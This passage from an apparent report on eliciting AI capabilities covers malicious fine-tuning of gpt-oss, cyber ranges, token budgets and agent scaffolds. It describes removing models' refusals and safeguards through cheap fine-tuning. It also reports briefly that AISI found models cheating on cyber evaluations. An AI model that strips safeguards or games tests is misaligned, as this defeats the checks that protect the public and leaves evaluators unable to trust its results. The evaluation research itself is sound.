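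On the cyber ranges, all models scored 0% without hints, but the two documents report different results with hints. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", while OpenAI states in the model card that no model solved any scenario even with hints. OpenAI ran 30 trials per test, so a model that solves a scenario once in 100 attempts on average would still have a 74% chance of failing all 30.

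The team then tried three other methods, but none added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

The team first tried supervised fine-tuning. They collected successful solutions from a precursor of o3 and trained gpt-oss to imitate them. They also had gpt-oss reword the solutions to make them closer to what it would write itself. Such demonstrations had worked best on the password-locked models, but here neither the original nor the reworded solutions helped.

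Next, they changed the scaffold so that the model proposed several actions at each step and chose the best one. This brought only minor gains.

The last method was to allow more attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many the model would need to reach 75% on the professional challenges, using the formula

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate on a single attempt, and α measures how independent repeated attempts are. They are fully independent when α is 1, but at lower values later attempts tend to repeat earlier mistakes and add less. Suppose p is 20%, an invented value. With independent attempts, the model would pass 75% after seven. With an α of 0.31, it would need about 367 attempts, the number the team estimated from the real scores.

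This estimate is rough because the formula approaches 100% as attempts increase, which assumes that the model would eventually solve every challenge. Some may be beyond it. Elsewhere in the paper, Wallace and colleagues write that reaching even 50% would take hundreds of attempts. They point out that an attacker searching open-source code for weaknesses on a private computer could make that many, but one trying to stay unnoticed on someone else's system probably could not.

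Extra attempts slowly raised the cybersecurity score but did not raise the biology score. This doesn't necessarily mean that cybersecurity capabilities are easier to elicit, because the two tests used the attempts differently. A cybersecurity challenge counts as solved if any attempt finds the flag, whereas majority voting in biology needs the right answer to be the most common one. When the model itself had to choose among its possible actions in the cybersecurity tests, extra computation also helped little.

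### Refusal, missing information and missing agentic ability

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to removing refusals and to web browsing. Neither helped in cybersecurity, because the original model never refused a cybersecurity task in their tests and browsing rarely provided anything useful. Most of the cybersecurity failures they saw were general agent failures, such as misunderstanding a tool's time limits, waiting on slow commands, using tools incorrectly, ignoring hints or abandoning a promising approach too early.

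| Obstacle | What the evaluator sees | What might remove it | Biology tests | Cybersecurity tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines a task it could do | Training to comply, or a different prompt | Large on one test | None |
| Missing information | The model tries but lacks a fact | Web browsing, or training on the subject | Browsing helped | Browsing rarely helped |
| Missing agentic ability | The model loses track of time, tools or its plan | More practice on long tasks, or a better scaffold | Little tested | The most common cause of failure |

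These obstacles take different kinds of work to overcome. Refusal can hide a complete ability, and removing it adds nothing to the model's knowledge. Browsing gives the model facts from outside. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss answered only 16.8% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly without a browser, so browsing could help it a lot. Poor management of a long task is harder to fix, because a model that complies and has the facts it needs can still wait too long for a command to finish.

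The explanation fits the results, but refusal accounts for less of the biology gain than it first seems to. The released model refused often on only one of the four main tests, Gryphon Free Response, and OpenAI checked that it never refused on ProtocolQA. Any gains on the other three tests must therefore come almost entirely from browsing and the biology training itself. Wallace and colleagues don't quantify each contribution.

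The evidence on browsing in cybersecurity is also somewhat ambiguous. Another model classified the transcripts. By its count, the fine-tuned model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing produced helpful information 4% of the time. If the 4% refers to all runs, browsing helped in about 15% of the runs that tried it. The team had also blocked websites with solutions to the challenges, which a fair test required. A browser might be more useful against real software with publicly known weaknesses than for artificial puzzles.

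### Is cybersecurity harder to elicit than biology?

The study doesn't establish that cybersecurity skill is harder to elicit than biology knowledge, because the two domains differed in their obstacles as well as in the capabilities tested.

Refusals depend on how the developer trained the model, and they can affect cybersecurity as well as biology. An August 2026 article in The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, describes an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity test. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the cybersecurity or biology tasks. Training the models not to refuse would presumably have raised Opus 4.7's cybersecurity score a great deal, but not GLM-5.2's score in either domain. Which domain gains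 most from removing refusals therefore depends on the model.

The tests also differed in form. The main biology tests consist of questions, though the model may look things up before answering, while the cybersecurity tests require it to act in a computer system over many steps. Fine-tuning might have raised scores on a computer security quiz as much as it did on the biology questions, and raised scores on a long task of planning and running biological experiments as little as it did on the cyber ranges. An evaluator would need both kinds of test in both domains to separate the effect of subject from the effect of form.

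Another difference is that gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning on coding problems and tool use before any malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues therefore find it unsurprising that a little more training on cybersecurity did not help much. The same extra training might do far more for a model without that earlier training.

The flat cybersecurity score could have two explanations. Earlier training may have already brought out nearly all the model could do, leaving a small elicitation gap, or the gap may have been large and the team's methods failed to close it. Only the first would reassure a developer about to release a model, but the score would be flat either way. Failures such as giving up too soon suggest that the model may have had some ability it didn't show. But o3's higher score isn't evidence of a gap in gpt-oss, because o3 is a different model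 with its own upper limit.

The definition of elicitation difficulty makes the problem worse. A model that gains almost nothing from training starts close to its provisional ceiling, so cybersecurity counts as *easy* to elicit. On the cyber ranges without hints, the provisional ceiling is zero, so the model reaches 90% of it with no effort. On Gryphon Free Response, the released model scores zero because of refusals while the ceiling is above 20%, so that test ranks as harder. The ranking is absurd as a claim about biology and cybersecurity, and it shows that a provisional ceiling means little when no method has worked.

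Wallace and colleagues' methods had limits that may matter more in cybersecurity than in biology. Their scaffolds gave the model little more than a browser or a command line, and they cite earlier work in which scaffolds that track progress and delegate parts of a task did better. Their training challenges covered cryptography well but included no real, previously unknown software weaknesses. They also did not report training on the cyber ranges, where reinforcement learning would have run into the same exploration problem as on the password-locked models.

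In the model card, OpenAI presents the biology tests as an attempt to find the upper bound of the model's capability, but says the cybersecurity scores are probably lower bounds, because a better scaffold or better elicitation could raise them substantially. This difference matters when comparing how hard the two domains are to elicit, because the biology results may come from something closer to a full effort.

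### What the outside reviewers asked for

Three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) examined the method for OpenAI and made 22 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted 11. In response, OpenAI added training on protocol mistakes, created TroubleshootingBench and tested the scaffold that chooses among several actions. It declined to use such scaffolds in all the evaluations because it expected little further gain.

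METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and later judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the seven that concerned elicitation. OpenAI asked only for proposals that it could complete within 14 working days, and METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement under which OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model, or what an attacker could do with more resources than assumed.

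METR was particularly interested in ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the experts. It therefore seemed especially important in deciding whether a model had reached High capability. An early version of the test had overestimated the models, so OpenAI corrected it and retested them all. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not reveal them to METR and has not published the scores that would count as High. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close the fine-tuned model came, or whether a modestly better elicitation method would have changed the verdict.

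### Open-weight models in 2026

gpt-oss is a model from 2025, and cybersecurity capability has risen greatly since then, so its zeros on the cyber ranges don't show what current models can do there. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps it had ever measured. Open-weight models have improved too. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2's cybersecurity capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier.

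*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. But CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards only with prompts designed to get around refusals. CAISI notes that anyone who runs the model privately can circumvent its safeguards, however well they resist such prompts.

Removing refusals alone seems to be cheap. According to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, Yong and colleagues stripped the safeguards from Kimi K2.5, a newer open-weight model, with about $500 of fine-tuning, and the model appeared to keep nearly all its capabilities. The $500 paid only for removing safeguards, whereas Wallace and colleagues removed refusals and then tried to make a model better at biology or cybersecurity.

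GLM-5.3 is evidence that the small cybersecurity gain from fine-tuning gpt-oss doesn't reflect a general limit of fine-tuning. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai improved the model's coding and agentic work solely by fine-tuning its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The training included practice on cybersecurity tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known software weaknesses, ahead of two leading closed models.

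We can't tell from that score alone how much the cybersecurity practice contributed, or how much of the ability GLM-5.2 already had. Z.ai also started from a much stronger model, and a developer training its flagship product may well spend more than the attacker Wallace and colleagues imagined. But Z.ai considered the improvement large enough to delay releasing the weights while it tested the model's safety.

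## Long tasks and the size of the inference budget

Most of gpt-oss's cybersecurity failures were general agent failures, such as waiting on a slow command or dropping a promising approach too early. These faults rarely show up when a model answers a single question, but they have many chances to occur in a task with many steps. A larger inference budget can help because it lets the model keep working, check its results and try again.

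### How reliability compounds

If a task has 32 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p³².

| Success rate per step | Success rate for all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 95% to 98% raises the success rate on the whole task by 33 points. On a quiz of 100 separate questions, luck could easily produce a three-point difference. An evaluator might therefore rate two models as equal when one would finish the long task more than twice as often as the other.

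Agents can also notice and repair mistakes. Suppose the agent with 95% reliability notices half of its failed steps and can retry each of those once, with the same chance of success. Its success rate on the task rises from 19% to 43%. If it notices every failure, the rate rises to 92%, with an average of 1.6 extra attempts per task. Repair would therefore take few extra attempts if mistakes were spread evenly across the steps.

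A long task needs a much larger inference budget when one step is much harder than the rest. If 31 steps are nearly certain to succeed and the other works one time in ten, a single attempt at each step gives about a 10% chance of finishing. Ten attempts at the hard step raise this to 65%, and 22 attempts to 90%. If each attempt takes a million tokens, the model needs a budget of more than 20 million tokens to reach 90%. Even a budget that large won't help if the model doesn't detect that the step failed, or if the failure did damage it can't undo, such as deleting a file it needed.

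*ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which has agents do five tasks in a row, gives some evidence that more thinking reduces such failures. When Gemini 3.1 Pro ran at a higher reasoning effort, the share of runs in which it completed all five tasks rose from 55% to 100%, and from 10% to 90% in a harder version of the test. Each of these figures comes from only 20 runs. If the tasks were independent, the increase in the harder version would mean that the success rate on each task rose from about 63% to 98%.

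### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

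GPT-5.5 then finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to the news site The Decoder, or 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could be luck, but the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

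These completions required a large token budget. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), no model could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluation capped at 10 million would have recorded no completions. The Decoder describes an AISI chart of steps against tokens in which older models such as GPT-4o level off early, while the newest climb steeply after the first million tokens. The first version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so even its score at that budget is a lower bound.

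If every step were equally risky and the first failure ended the run, an average of 16 steps would mean that about one run in five completed the task. None of Opus 4.6's ten runs did, which would happen only about 9% of the time under those assumptions, so a few hard steps probably stop most runs. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model, did about as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

It's hard to tell what causes such a stall. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) notes that the model may lack the cyber skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short, self-contained cyber tasks, but on the range it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. An unrelated obstacle in a long task can also prevent a model from showing a capability. Cooling Tower is meant to test attacks on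 industrial control systems, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability with industrial systems.

The ranges are easier than well-defended networks because they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI reported in July 2026 that it found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so some recorded successes may have come from shortcuts the testers did not intend.

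### Task length as a guide to the budget

There is good evidence for an order of elicitation difficulty within this one method. For 78 of its own cyber challenges and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI recorded the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one. Tasks that take people longer needed more tokens. The relationship is roughly a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, so doubling the human time multiplies the tokens by 1.6 to 2. An evaluator can use this order before running a test, since human time is already known or can be estimated.

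AISI's round figures are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures give only a rough idea because they grow faster than the exponent allows. By the exponent, an hour-long task should take at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. The analysis leaves out every task that no agent solved. AISI warns that individual tasks vary a lot around the trend and that it has tested only these two domains.

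Some exceptions are large. AISI has six self-contained cyber tasks that take experts at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all of them on every attempt with no more than 2.5 million tokens each. The Last Ones, a cyber range, takes an expert about twice as long but needed at least twelve times that budget, possibly because the model must carry what it learns on one machine over to the next.

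When an evaluator sets one cap for all tasks, it cuts off the longest ones first. This matters for *time horizons*, which METR uses to summarise what agents can do. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time. The compounding arithmetic gives an idea of how far apart the two should be. If the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of the task, the horizon at success rate q is

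t(q) = t(50%) × ln q / ln 0.5

A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would then have an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes and a 95% horizon of about four and a half minutes. The relevant horizon depends on the use. A company that delegates work to an agent wants high reliability, but an attacker who can retry unnoticed may need to succeed only once.

Both horizons have grown quickly. AISI estimates that METR's 80% horizon for leading models has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if Mythos Preview is included. For its own cyber tasks, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the 50% and 80% horizons were both doubling every eight months. At equal rates the ratio between the horizons stays constant, so models were completing longer tasks, but the 80% horizon was not catching up with the 50% horizon. By February 2026, AISI's estimate of the 80% horizon's doubling time on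 these tasks had fallen to 4.7 months.

The token budget can change a model's time horizon as much as several months of progress can. When AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, one recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. For the leading models, it rose from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation if the tasks are the same as in AISI's earlier post, where the longest takes 12 hours. In that post, AISI also said that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high to calculate a horizon.

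Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes two reasons why agents use more computation. They may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or they may be spending more on a task relative to what a person would cost. In AISI's figures for the leading models, the token cap grew twentyfold and the time horizon sevenfold, so the cap per hour of human work roughly tripled, from 1.25 to 3.6 million tokens. This suggests that both reasons apply.

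### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator can spend the same number of tokens on one long attempt or on several short ones. Suppose a model solves a task in 30% of attempts capped at 5 million tokens and in 40% of attempts capped at 20 million. Four short attempts use no more tokens than one long one, and if they are independent, at least one succeeds 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the long attempt. On The Last Ones, splitting the budget this way would be useless, because none of three 10-million-token attempts could finish, even though together they use as many tokens as one 30-million-token attempt.

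McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared both approaches for AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added existing results from AISI's cyber challenges and The Last Ones. On the five benchmarks, they allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, had the model summarise its earlier work when its context window filled up, and let it submit up to 999 answers. Parallel attempts helped most on questions answered in text and least on tasks where the model changes files or programs as it works.

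Larger budgets helped on cyber challenges, command-line tasks, research-level mathematics (only 12 problems) and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. On HealthBench, which grades answers in medical conversations, AISI reports that every model levelled off within the usual budget. Fine-tuning had nearly the opposite effect on gpt-oss, which improved on biology but barely on hacking. The order of difficulty may therefore reverse between the two methods, but the comparison is only suggestive because the models differ and medical advice isn't laboratory biology.

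Even where a larger budget helps, each equal gain takes more tokens than the last. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a joint project with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

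AISI suggests tracking the *cost per success*, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for anything to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. In AISI's example, if every attempt used its full budget, a success would take about 40 million tokens with the smaller cap and 167 million with the larger. The larger cap is better for estimating the most the model can do in one attempt, and the smaller one for estimating what a success would cost an attacker.

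AISI thinks more computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program. In the cyber tests, the model learned whether it had succeeded. An attacker often learns this too, because a successful attack opens the system, but someone who asks for medical advice may not find out for months whether it worked. Agents' own checks are not always reliable. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), Claude Code was overconfident about its results in 83% of its runs on one task, and overconfidence did not appear to fall as reasoning effort rose.

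The success curves in these cyber tests are cumulative. Once a run has solved the task, it counts as solved at every higher budget, so the curves can't show harm from a larger budget.

### Where more computation does not help

In tests that require one final answer without feedback, agents sometimes do worse than models that answer directly. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to predict developments in research, such as which of four papers would get the most citations. In one condition, the model answered from the question alone. In another, it worked as an agent that could search files of earlier evidence, with a limit of 15, 30 or 50 messages.

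With 50 messages, accuracy on questions about what particular professors would work on rose from near zero to about two-thirds, and accuracy on citations rose by about 10 points. Predictions of which papers would win awards barely changed on average. Where direct answers were already fairly good, many combinations of model and task scored lower with an agent than with direct answers.

One reason is that an agent can run out of messages before it answers. Of 1,759 runs that Ye and colleagues had another model classify, 28.7% reached the message limit before finishing, and in more than half of those the agent had been repeating the same steps. On the award questions, which have four possible answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.5% as an agent, while random guessing would average 25%. A score that low probably reflects many runs with no answer, although consistently choosing the wrong award could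 also produce it.

All eleven models scored higher with a limit of 50 messages than with a limit of 15. Three of them scored one or two points lower at 50 than at 30, a difference that could be chance on a set of about 1,100 questions. One of the three, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used only 2% more tokens at 50 than at 30, so the higher limit hardly changed what it did.

Reasoning effort affects how a model works from the first step, while a token cap only determines when it must stop. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 runs. Those 21 include ties as well as losses, and the runs used models that newer ones have since replaced, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini.

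Newer models give mixed results:

| Test | Model | Scores at rising levels of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Financial spreadsheets | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.9, 88.3, 90.1 |
| Analysis of particle physics data | Claude Opus 5.5 | at most 11%, then 36%, 49%, 38% |

The spreadsheet scores, from *MBABench-2.0* (2026), rise slightly with each effort level. In the physics test, from *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), the lowest level is clearly too little, but the other three are indistinguishable. Each has only three sessions, and scores at the default level ranged from 8% to 89%. The highest level cost twice as much as the default.

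*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that agents at higher effort often solve more tasks overall but fail some that they had solved at lower effort. A Guttman scale would require every task solved at lower effort to be solved at higher effort too, so these results don't fit one. According to the study, chance may explain some of the failures. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task at either level, it will solve it at the lower level and fail at the higher one a quarter of the time. An evaluator has to repeat each task several times at each level to find out whether higher effort caused any of the failures.

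Records of past runs can be misleading too, because harder tasks use more computation and also fail more often. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which has agents write research proposals, found no positive link between how much computation a run used and its score. Raising the limit on turns, however, increased the average score from 0.290 to 0.465 and the share of runs that produced a valid proposal from 60% to 100%. If invalid runs scored zero, valid proposals averaged about 0.48 with the small budget and 0.465 with the large one, so the extra budget let more runs produce a valid proposal but did not make the valid proposals better.

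### Whether stronger models gain more

AISI's results mostly suggest that stronger models make better use of a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared three generations each of Claude and GPT models with the same scaffold and budgets. The newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. In AISI's cyber tests, the growth trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

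But a stronger model doesn't always gain more. When Ye and colleagues raised the limit from 15 to 50 messages, GPT-5.2 gained more than the much smaller GPT-5 nano (22.2 points to 12.1), but among the Claude models, the small Haiku 4.5 gained slightly more than Opus 4.5 (26.7 points to 24.5). In *OccuBench* (2026), a test of professional tasks, higher reasoning effort raised GPT-5.2's score from 54.7% to 82.2% but Opus 4.6's only from 70.2% to 73.8%. Part of that difference comes from the settings, since GPT-5.2 started with no reasoning and Opus 4.6 with a low level.

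When a stronger model gains more from extra tokens, the same task becomes harder to elicit under the definition of elicitation difficulty used here. In an invented example, a weak model levels off at 6 of the range's 32 steps after 2 million tokens, while a strong one needs 90 million to approach its ceiling of 30 steps. Suppose both need 5 million tokens to approach their ceilings on a set of programming puzzles. The puzzles are then harder to elicit than the range for the weak model, but easier for the strong one. This reversal between models under the same method contradicts the weak form of the ordering assumption.

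None of these studies shows such a reversal for a specific pair of tasks, but older models plateaued early on The Last Ones, which makes one plausible. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. A budget large enough for last year's model may therefore be too small for its successor. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether more computation still lets a model solve harder tasks. Evaluators would have to repeat that check for each new model.

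## The same model under different agent scaffolds

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one scaffold and 99.9% on the same games with another. Both scores come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. The higher score cost less. A new scaffold changes what the model sees at each step and what happens to its answers, whereas a larger token budget lets the model work for longer within the same scaffold.

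### What a scaffold does

A language model turns text into more text. To make an agent out of it, the scaffold runs a loop:

1. Build a prompt from the standing instructions, the task, a description of the tools and the saved part of the history.
2. Send the prompt to the model and receive its reply.
3. Translate the reply into a command. If that fails, ask again or give up.
4. Run the command and add the result to the history.
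5. If the history no longer fits in the model's context window, delete or summarise part of it.
6. Submit the result if the stopping rule applies. Otherwise, return to step 1.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, explain how choices at most of these steps can change a score while the model stays the same.

The loop can be simple or elaborate. In ReAct, a common design, the model takes an action, reads the result and repeats. Before every action, METR's Triframe calls the model once for strategic advice and several more times to propose actions. It then makes another set of calls to rate the proposals, and only the best-rated action goes ahead.

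Tools determine which strategies are practical. A model that can't run code has to trace every path through a maze in writing. When ARC Prize tested Astra in a scaffold that let it run its own programs, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game and later added programs to handle combat and moving patrols.

The translation step can turn a good decision into a failure. According to *Benchmarking Agent*, ARC Prize's software accepts either a sentence that contains the name of an available action or a structured command with exactly one action. A scaffold that accepted only the command would reject the sentence, even though the model had chosen the same move. Over a long task, even rare unreadable replies could end most runs if the scaffold didn't let the model retry.

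Context management matters most in long tasks. If the scaffold deletes the oldest messages when the context window fills up, a password found at step 3 may be gone when the model needs it at step 300. If the scaffold summarizes those messages instead, the password is preserved only if the summary includes it.

The stopping rule can also hide an ability, because a model may stop too early. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), a short control program resumes the conversation whenever the model stops before the task has ended. If the model has done nothing since the conversation was last resumed, the program adds a reminder to act. A separate program can restart a stalled run up to ten times.

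### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. The score combines the levels completed with the number of actions taken, relative to human players. So a score of 62.7% doesn't mean that the model finished 62.7% of the games.

ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each of two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses.

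| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. At maximum effort the harnesses differ by 36 points, and at high effort by 45.

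If we take 99.9% as the provisional ceiling, the 90% mark for elicitation difficulty is 89.9%. Astra passes this mark with reasoning switched off when it uses the Provider Adapter, but doesn't pass it at any effort level with the Standard harness. By this definition, eliciting the capability to play the same games by raising reasoning effort is trivial with the Provider Adapter and impossible with the Standard harness.

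The harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one step to the next. In the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by *compaction*, which replaces the earlier conversation with a condensed version.

OpenAI had already argued in July that the official harness was lowering its models' scores. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, could see its past moves and short notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the oldest moves disappeared as well. Retaining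 the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth of the output tokens.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion. Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter than with the other harness, counting only the combinations of game and effort level that it solved with both.

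A scaffold can also raise a score by containing the solution. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of that 97.1% probably came from the people who wrote the harness. The Provider Adapter contains no strategy for any particular game, so Astra's gain is much better evidence of an ability that did not show under the Standard harness.

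### What an evaluator can conclude from each score

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through one minimal interface that favours no provider. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with this harness. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with its provider's context management, and plans to report both results on its leaderboard.

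Zhu and colleagues similarly distinguish comparing models in a shared scaffold from comparing complete agent systems. Scores from the first depend on the shared scaffold, and scores from the second don't isolate the model's contribution. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison that mixed the two, setting Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

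An evaluator who wants to know the most Astra can do should use the 99.9% figure, because anyone with access to OpenAI's interface can turn on the same features. A given scaffold also elicits some models' capabilities better than others'. OpenAI says it trains its models with their private reasoning retained, so a scaffold that discards that reasoning may hurt them more than it hurts models that rely on it less.

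### One changed instruction

Rodionov also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5 on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. He used agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can write files and run programs.

Two of his agents use the same code and tools for every kind of task and differ in one instruction. The *baseline* agent's prompt tells it to continue until the task is complete, while the *stop-and-report* agent's prompt tells it to stop and report any problem or uncertainty. The control program, not a human, receives the report and replies with a reminder of the goal and a suggestion to reread the task description if necessary.

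The other two agents are specific to ARC-AGI-3. The first is the stop-and-report agent plus a script that restarts a level after the game is lost. The second is a fully *specialised* agent, which also organises the record by level and attempt and makes the model keep a written account of how the game works.

Each cell shows the average score over 25 games, followed by the number of tokens used, in millions, with input tokens weighted less than output tokens.

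| Model and effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | With scripted restarts | Specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% (9.4) | 34.9% (14.2) | 45.9% (42.2) | 53.2% (64.1) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% (16.1) | 52.4% (20.2) | 61.4% (45.5) | 71.1% (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% (16.3) | 77.3% (16.6) | 84.6% (18.4) | 92.2% (27.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% (15.3) | 91.0% (18.0) | 93.3% (18.9) | 97.9% (26.3) |

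At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol thus scored between 13.3% and 97.9% on the public games, depending on the scaffold. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so the scaffold determines whether the model looks much worse or much better than people. Different experimenters obtained the lowest and highest scores, and Rodionov's agents also received images and could run programs, so no single feature explains the whole range.

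The scripted restarts closed 34 to 60% of the gap between the stop-and-report agent and the specialised one. They gave the model no new information, because the task description already included the instruction to restart after losing and avoid restarting otherwise. The model apparently did not follow this instruction reliably without the script.

The specialised scaffold closes 35% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score in the top row, and 79% in the bottom row, where the model is stronger. Its lead over the baseline falls from 25.6 points to 8.3, but the baseline in the bottom row is only 10.4 points short of a perfect score, so the smaller lead doesn't show that stronger models need the scaffold less.

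Rodionov warns that added inference may explain the gains. In every row, the agents with higher scores also cost more. Asking a model to report its difficulties may make it reason more at exactly the points where it is unsure, and the experiments don't separate the effect of this extra reasoning from that of better use of the information it has. The higher scores could also cause the higher costs, because an agent that reaches more levels plays more of the game.

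The table contains evidence on both sides. For GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort, the stop-and-report instruction added 6.5 points while using less than 2% more tokens, so the amount of inference can hardly explain the gain, though the timing of that inference might. For GPT-5.5, raising the effort setting from high to extra high lifted the baseline to 50.5%. The specialised agent scored only slightly higher at high effort, 53.2%, and cost four times as much. An evaluator with little money would have done better to raise the effort setting than to build the specialised scaffold.

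### Three scaffolds on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five models. GAIA's questions test a general assistant on tasks such as searching the web and reading files. Starace used the 53 questions at Level 1 and the 86 at Level 2, with three attempts at each. He published his hypotheses before collecting the data and kept the models' reasoning modes off.

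The first scaffold was ReAct. In the second, *planner-actor-rater*, the model takes three roles in turn, planning the work, doing it and checking the result. In the third, *planner-executor*, the model writes one plan and then carries it out.

The "widest gap" columns give the difference in percentage points between a model's best and worst scaffold. The last two columns compare only the two planning scaffolds, and a positive number means planner-actor-rater did better.

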